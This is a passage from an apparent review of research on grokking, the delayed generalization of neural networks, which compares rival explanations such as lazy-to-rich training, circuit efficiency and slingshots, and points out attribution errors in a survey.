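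Most of the hypotheses correspond to rows in the first table. Hu and colleagues add another, describing training as a sequence of moves between hidden states inferred from statistics of the weights. Some states are detours that systematically delay learning, and layer normalization or shortcuts between layers can remove them. This account identifies where a run loses time but doesn't explain what the network is doing there. Bhaskar and colleagues object to the competing-circuits explanation, proposing that language models first learn a shared core of simple rules, then generalize by learning to combine them.

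The survey is more reliable as an overview of the literature than as a record of who proposed what. It credits the rounding explanation to Beck and colleagues' paper on linear separability, but Prieto and colleagues proposed it. The references omit Prieto and colleagues' paper and Varma and colleagues' work on circuit efficiency. The survey also cites a paper on software testing as a source on the parity task.

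Its conclusion doesn't depend on these errors, but its suggestion that several mechanisms may combine needs more support. Bertolotti and Cazzola regard slingshots and the Goldilocks zone as compatible. This is doubtful within a single run, because the last layer's norm grows before a slingshot, whereas *Omnigrok* attributes late generalization to a falling norm.

### Rivals and partial answers

Some explanations answer different questions, so they don't compete. The Fourier circuit describes how a network adds, while circuit efficiency proposes why training comes to prefer that method. Neither predicts how long the delay lasts, and two networks can learn the same method after different delays. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, GELU and ReLU networks ended with equally concentrated frequencies in their embeddings, but the ReLU network took three times as long.

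The explanations compete mainly over why a network that fits its training data takes so long to generalize. Proposed causes include shrinking weights, lazy training, large logits, slingshots and slow directions in the data. Some of these may be steps in one process. For example, a large weight norm can enlarge the logits, and large outputs can keep training lazy. Slingshots are a more distinct alternative because generalization would come from bursts of change instead of a slow drift.

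On dataset size, orderly embeddings and circuit efficiency compete directly. Both predict a threshold, but ungrokking favours circuit efficiency.

Accuracy can jump abruptly because a growing signal overtakes noise, because lazy training ends within a small fraction of the total time, or because errors fall below a cut-off. More than one of these can happen in the same run.

### The case for a unified account

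Lazy-to-rich training is the strongest candidate for a general explanation. Large starting weights, a large output scale and weak weight decay can all prolong lazy training, so it could explain results that others attribute to each one separately. It also explains grokking without weight decay, with squared error and under plain gradient descent.

The lazy-to-rich theory is not a complete account of grokking, because it does not fit linear models or the transformer that Kumar and colleagues trained with AdamW. The weaker claim that networks generalize late when useful features form slowly covers nearly every network, but it does not explain why the features form slowly, which is the question the rival explanations address. Bertolotti and Cazzola similarly object that the theory gives little insight into what drives generalization after the lazy phase.

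Those who doubt that a unified account exists have different reasons. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* suggests that the explanations may describe one process at different levels of analysis, in which case they still need to be connected. In the dialogue with Dmitry, Kaarel raises the possibility that several independent processes produce the same curves.

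For modular arithmetic in transformers, the first view is plausible, because the norm, the logits and the features all change in the same run and affect one another. Across all the reported cases, the second view fits the evidence better. Ridge regression generalizes late as its random starting weights decay, without learning any features. Xu and colleagues (2023) studied networks on a classification task with some deliberately wrong labels. These networks generalized late by learning features, yet kept the wrong labels they had memorized.
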